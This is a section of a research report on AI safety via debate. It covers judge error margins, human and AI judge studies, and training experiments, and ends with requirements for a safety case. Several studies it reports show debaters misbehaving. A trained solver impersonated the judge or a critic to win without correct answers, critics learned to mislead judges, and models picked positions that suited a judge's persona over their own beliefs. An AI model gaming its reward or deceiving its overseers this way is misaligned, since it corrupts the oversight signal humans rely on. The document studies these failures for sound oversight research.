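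## Whether real judges and trained models deliver the guarantee

The theorems about prover-estimator debate assume a judge who rules correctly on the last small claim. The combined theorem also assumes that training brings both debaters close to an equilibrium. Several experiments from 2026 are relevant to these assumptions, though most use much simpler debates, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and gives a verdict.

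### How much judge error the margin can absorb

In the debate about twelve studies, with ρ = 4 and two splits, a judge who wrongly rejected 2% of correct hospital results wiped out the honest Alice's guaranteed payoff of 1/64. If the judge makes this mistake with probability e and Bob is honest, her expected payoff under the strategy from the completeness proof is 1/64 − e, which is negative once e exceeds 1/64, or about 1.6%. For any other argument, the error rate that wipes out the margin likewise equals the guaranteed payoff, 1/ρ^(d+1).

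| Stability parameter ρ | Splits d | Error rate that cancels the honest margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 12 | 2 | 0.06% |

If Alice knows the judge's habits, she can even profit from the judge's mistakes. By calling Bob's estimate too high, she earns e on average although the claim is true. Bob's best reply is to lower his estimate to 1 − e, the probability that the judge will accept the claim. With an imperfect judge, the last round therefore rewards both debaters for predicting the ruling, whether or not it is correct.

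Random mistakes are easy to reduce by taking a majority vote. If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only about 0.9% of the time, which is within the 1.6% limit. Voting doesn't help with mistakes that most judges share, and a debater who knows of such a mistake can steer the debate towards it.

### Human and AI judges of the same debates

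When one debater defends a true claim and the other a false one, the judge's accuracy equals the honest debater's win rate. An accuracy of c gives the honest debater an expected payoff of 2c − 1, so studies with this design come closest to measuring whether honesty has a positive payoff.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each defending one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. Each judge chose a statement before the debate and again after it. By design, about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

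Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a comparison where a single AI consultant argued for one statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. On a scale from −1 to +1, the honest debater's expected payoff would have been −0.17 if judges had voted on their first impressions, and the debate raised it to +0.15.

The evidence for a positive payoff is weaker than the evidence for an improvement in accuracy. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 judges. With so few judges, the 95% confidence interval, calculated for this report, is roughly 47% to 68% for the final accuracy and −0.05 to +0.35 for the payoff. Judges who start below 50% would improve even by guessing at random.

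The table adds some of the AI judges, without any belief planted in them beforehand.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Honest debater's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 41.3% | 57.6% | +0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | +0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | +0.58 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −0.05 |

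Among these AI judges, only GPT-5.2 improved by a statistically significant amount, and Gemma got significantly worse. Yet the honest debater did far better with the larger models as judges than with people, because those models usually had the right answer before the debate. A debater's payoff depends on the judge's final accuracy, so it can be high even when the judge didn't need the debate.

Judges' prior beliefs made a large difference. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. An honest debater facing only such judges would expect a payoff of about −0.84. Claude may have partly been obeying the instruction, but the result shows how far a shared misconception could push the reward in the wrong direction.

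Groups of people did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined individual human verdicts into votes weighted by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, for a payoff of +0.31. Discussion among the judges did not improve this result. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority switched to the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, judges in a wrong minority switched more often than judges in a correct one.

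A trainer could also keep only the verdicts that human judges were confident about. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges in the same sample. But using this filter would discard almost three quarters of the verdicts, and debaters trained on the remaining ones would learn to make judges feel confident.

### Rhetoric that shifts the verdict

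The debaters in that study were not instructed to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately added such tactics in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Two AI debaters argued over who had committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In the manipulated versions, one side repeated an early framing of the case, used fallacies or jargon, or spoke at greater length.

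Each of 369 participants judged one debate. On average, the tactics moved 8.6% of all verdicts towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9% to 14.2%. If only the liar uses them, the honest debater's expected payoff falls by about 0.17, slightly more than the payoff of +0.15 that human judges gave honesty in the study by Carro and colleagues. Training would encourage an honest debater to use the tactics too, since they help either side.

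The result pools all four tactics, none of which had a statistically significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulations that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so the study shows that effective rhetoric can bias people, but not how often trained debaters would discover it. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants.

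Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Those rates would give the honest debater a payoff of +0.26 when speaking first and −0.18 when speaking second. However, the study used only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so the difference may partly reflect which stories were easier to solve.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the opposite order effect, an advantage for the second speaker. The study used questions without a known correct answer and gave the judge a persona. Models argued more persuasively for positions they believed, which should help honesty. But when they could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that suited the judge's persona over the one they believed. A win-or-lose reward would strengthen this preference.

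### Debate as a source of reward labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a weaker model can label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong. The stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for it. The debate version added a critic, who could agree or disagree with the solution. Both sides could win, so the game was not zero-sum.

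Adding the critic improved the labels for three of five pairs of debater and judge. In those three pairs, the judge's approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejection rate for correct answers hardly changed. In the terms of the theorems, the critic improved soundness with little effect on completeness. If the payoff is +1 for approval and −1 for rejection, the expected payoff falls by about 0.15 to 0.20 for a wrong answer and stays about the same for a correct one.

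Elasky and colleagues found two conditions behind the split. The critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge had to check the critic's objections. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Because they had only five pairs, they treat the explanation as a hypothesis.

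Further rounds made almost no difference, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. But the judge could see the whole problem and the whole solution in these tasks, so the results are weak evidence about recursive debate, which theorists designed for arguments too long for the judge to read.

### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou trained models on a version of prover-estimator debate. Their questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages of several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split the claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose one to split further. GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0 checked the last claim several times, and the majority of those checks decided the outcome.

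Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates for each question in a batch. The estimator (Bob) learned in every iteration and the prover (Alice) in every fifth, so the prover had at most 20 updates. This schedule follows the theory, in which Bob should adapt faster than Alice.

The estimator learned to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Reinforcement learning rewarded the prover for finding the estimator's mistakes and for splits that led to correct answers. A penalty kept the prover close to the original model.

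Neither debater clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without a steady trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, with rewards close to zero. The largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't translate into strategies that models can learn by gradual optimisation, and they call the failure structural. Their setup doesn't support such a general conclusion, because the prover hardly changed. The experiment shows that the prover didn't learn, not that it converged on a bad strategy. They acknowledge that a frozen prover would probably have behaved in much the same way.

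The game also differed from the one in the theorems because the estimator's reward was not the negative of the prover's. A Brier score encourages the accurate probabilities Bob needs, but it penalises an error of a given size equally in every round, whereas the theorem's payoffs grow as the debate approaches its last round, round 0. With ρ = 4 and two splits, an error of 0.1 can reduce Bob's payoff by about 0.006 in round 2, the first round, and by 0.1 in round 0. The Brier score also doesn't measure whether his probabilities for the subclaims fit his earlier estimate for the claim.

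The estimator received labels for subclaims from much stronger models, which made its task easier in one respect than the theory assumes, but it still didn't learn to judge the subclaims. This supports Guan and Hou's narrower point that estimating such probabilities is hard for small models reading long texts.

The prover didn't meet the conditions of the completeness theorem either. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim didn't represent the main claim and the second had little to do with the first. A reward can favour an honest strategy only if the prover has one available. Even if it did, the guaranteed payoff for ρ = 4 and d = 2 is only 0.016, too small to detect in rewards this noisy.

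Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation, and they give no results for two further baselines they describe, direct answering and conventional debate. They suggest curating coherent subclaims, training the estimator on them until its probabilities are reliable, and only then training both debaters together.

### Training stronger models on a verdict

Larger models can learn from a simpler debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Alice proposed a solution and Bob criticised it. The judge voted eight times, and Alice received the share r of votes in her favour. Bob received 1 − r, so their interests were directly opposed.

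Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell, and late in training almost all her answers contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and, more importantly, stayed close to that peak. It peaked at 72.6% without him and at 77.3% when the team rewarded correct answers directly. The team also paired debaters from slightly earlier and later stages of training. After about 40% of the training steps, neither side was clearly gaining on the other, which is some evidence that they had approached a stable point.

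The result depended on limiting Bob to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his criticisms grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. If Alice loses nearly every debate, her payoff is close to −1 on a ±1 scale whether she is right or wrong, so she can't expect a positive payoff and gains little by being honest. The team expects debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. It also reports that Wells and colleagues, in similar experiments, saw accuracy rise while the critic learned to mislead the judge.

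The reward influenced the debaters more than their instructions did. The team told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to quibble with them because agreeing with Alice lowered his reward. When the team told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions won more often.

### Selecting the best of many arguments

Full training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated their effect by selection in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each. A weaker judge scored every pair. The researchers then calculated what would happen if Alice drew n solutions at random and used the one with the highest score. Among N solutions ranked from worst to best, she picks the one with rank k with probability

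(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n.

With N = 50 and n = 10, she uses one of the five highest-scoring solutions about 65% of the time. Increasing n simulates stronger training for her, and selecting Bob's most damaging criticisms simulates stronger training for him.

On a set of programming problems, selecting Alice's solutions by the judge's score alone raised her win rate but lowered her accuracy. Adding a criticism removed this effect. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Selecting the best criticisms instead of using ordinary ones made no clear difference.

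This last result seems to make Bob's training unnecessary, but the main experiments covered only 28 problems, and the estimates were too noisy to detect a small effect. By contrast, the Google DeepMind team found that critics that didn't learn alongside Alice worked no better than having no critic. The two results may differ because training lets Alice learn tricks that work across many problems, while selection treats each problem separately.

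Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, also found that selection alone can exploit an AI judge in the same way that self-play learns to, in both programming and competition mathematics. These experiments measure whether Alice's selected answers are correct, but they don't show how often an honest debater would beat a dishonest one.

### Learning when only the verdict is visible

The equilibrium theorem describes debaters who already play well, but doesn't explain how they learn to. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies that learning. The debaters know that the judge belongs to some class of possible judges, but not exactly how the judge decides. In each round, they receive a question, one debater, Alice, proposes an answer, and they debate it. They then learn the verdict but never the correct answer. The paper counts how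 often Alice's answer is wrong.

One of their examples shows why Bob must resist. Alice chooses one of two answers and either a sound or an unsound argument. If she uses the sound argument, the judge picks the correct answer whatever Bob says, but if she uses the unsound one, the judge adopts whichever answer Bob names. Alice starts with a random combination and keeps it as long as she wins.

She starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument with probability 1/4. If Bob always agrees with her, she then wins every round and never changes her answer, so she averages at least T/4 mistakes over T rounds. If he always names the opposite answer, she averages at most 1.5 mistakes, however long the game lasts.

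Agreeing with Alice is a poor strategy for Bob, but his worst case doesn't show this, because he loses every round whatever he does if Alice has the sound argument. Lechner and colleagues therefore measure regret, which for Bob counts only the losses he could have avoided. They prove that Alice's mistakes never exceed the two debaters' combined regret. In this example, an ordinary zero-sum reward would also favour opposing Alice, since that never gives Bob a lower reward than agreeing and sometimes gives him a higher one.

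In another example, debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half the rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. Lechner and colleagues suggest that cooperative training deserves more attention. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of making as few mistakes as possible, which a trainer who doesn't know the correct answers can't reward directly.

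Their results on judge error are more worrying for debate. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic strategy for cooperating debaters can't avoid when every verdict is right. For every d there is a class of judges for which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, it can limit the extra mistakes from k wrong labels to little more than k. If 1% of verdicts are wrong and d is 20, a debate learner could be wrong in roughly 20% of rounds. This is a worst case for specially constructed judges, and real judges may cause far fewer mistakes.

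### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one that uses debate training to help make a system honest. According to Elasky and colleagues, the argument depends on debate supplying a reward that developers can trust. It also depends on assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

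A trustworthy reward has to favour honesty even when debaters search for the judge's weaknesses. The two studies with human judges tested debaters who had received instructions but no training against those judges. Neither study measured how often judges get the smallest claims wrong, an error rate that prover-estimator debate depends on.

Convergence means that training gets close enough to the equilibrium for the theorem to apply. In the earlier example with ρ = 4 and ε = 0.01, each debater's expected payoff had to be within 1/6,400 of a point of what its best strategy would earn. Win rates that have stopped changing can't confirm that training has come this close.

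Exploration means that a model tries honest strategies often enough for the reward to reinforce them. Alice recovered from the instruction to give wrong answers, which is encouraging, but the Google DeepMind team calls this a mild test and leaves deception learned in training to later work. None of these experiments was designed to produce obfuscated arguments, which contain flaws that neither debater can find.

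### Irving's proposals for systematic error

Repeated sampling can reduce random mistakes, but a safety case must also handle questions that most people get wrong in the same way. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) identifies this as a weak point of the safety case sketch. The usual theory assumes a procedure that would reach a safe answer if run in full with real human judgements, including their errors. Irving thinks designers are more likely to have a procedure that is safe only if people make no errors, or only random ones.

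He proposes the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution. Nobody needs to know which ones. The protocol lets Bob choose a rule for rejecting human answers on up to a fraction ε of the questions, and Bob can replace each rejected answer with any other. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument holds under every such set of errors.

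In the debate about twelve studies, an original example, Bob can overturn the claim by changing four of the 144 hospital results, two in each of two positive studies. If the distribution weights all 144 results equally, he needs ε to be at least 4/144, or about 2.8%. If ε is 2%, he can change only two results, and Alice wins.

If the distribution covers all the questions people normally answer, these 144 results may be such a tiny fraction of it that Bob could replace every one of them. Wei Dai similarly commented that the answers relevant to any one question may all fall within the fraction that Bob is allowed to reject. Irving had already warned that trained debaters might lead people to strange questions that are rare in normal life, where human judgement could be much worse. Developers could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters actually put to people. They can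 observe these questions, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

Bob's rule also has to cover too many questions for him to write it down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever a human answer comes up, the protocol asks Cliff whether to reject it, then resets him so that he can't adapt to the debate. Developers can check how often Cliff rejects answers, without any human judgement, by asking him about a random sample of questions. But before the debate begins, Cliff would have to foresee which answers will matter, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

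Wei Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε without knowing the correct answers. Irving suggested comparing ordinary human answers with those of expert teams given more time, where possible. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops being useful for its task and then lower it slightly. For arguments like the one about the twelve studies, this second method would put ε just below 2.8%, even if people were wrong more often than that.
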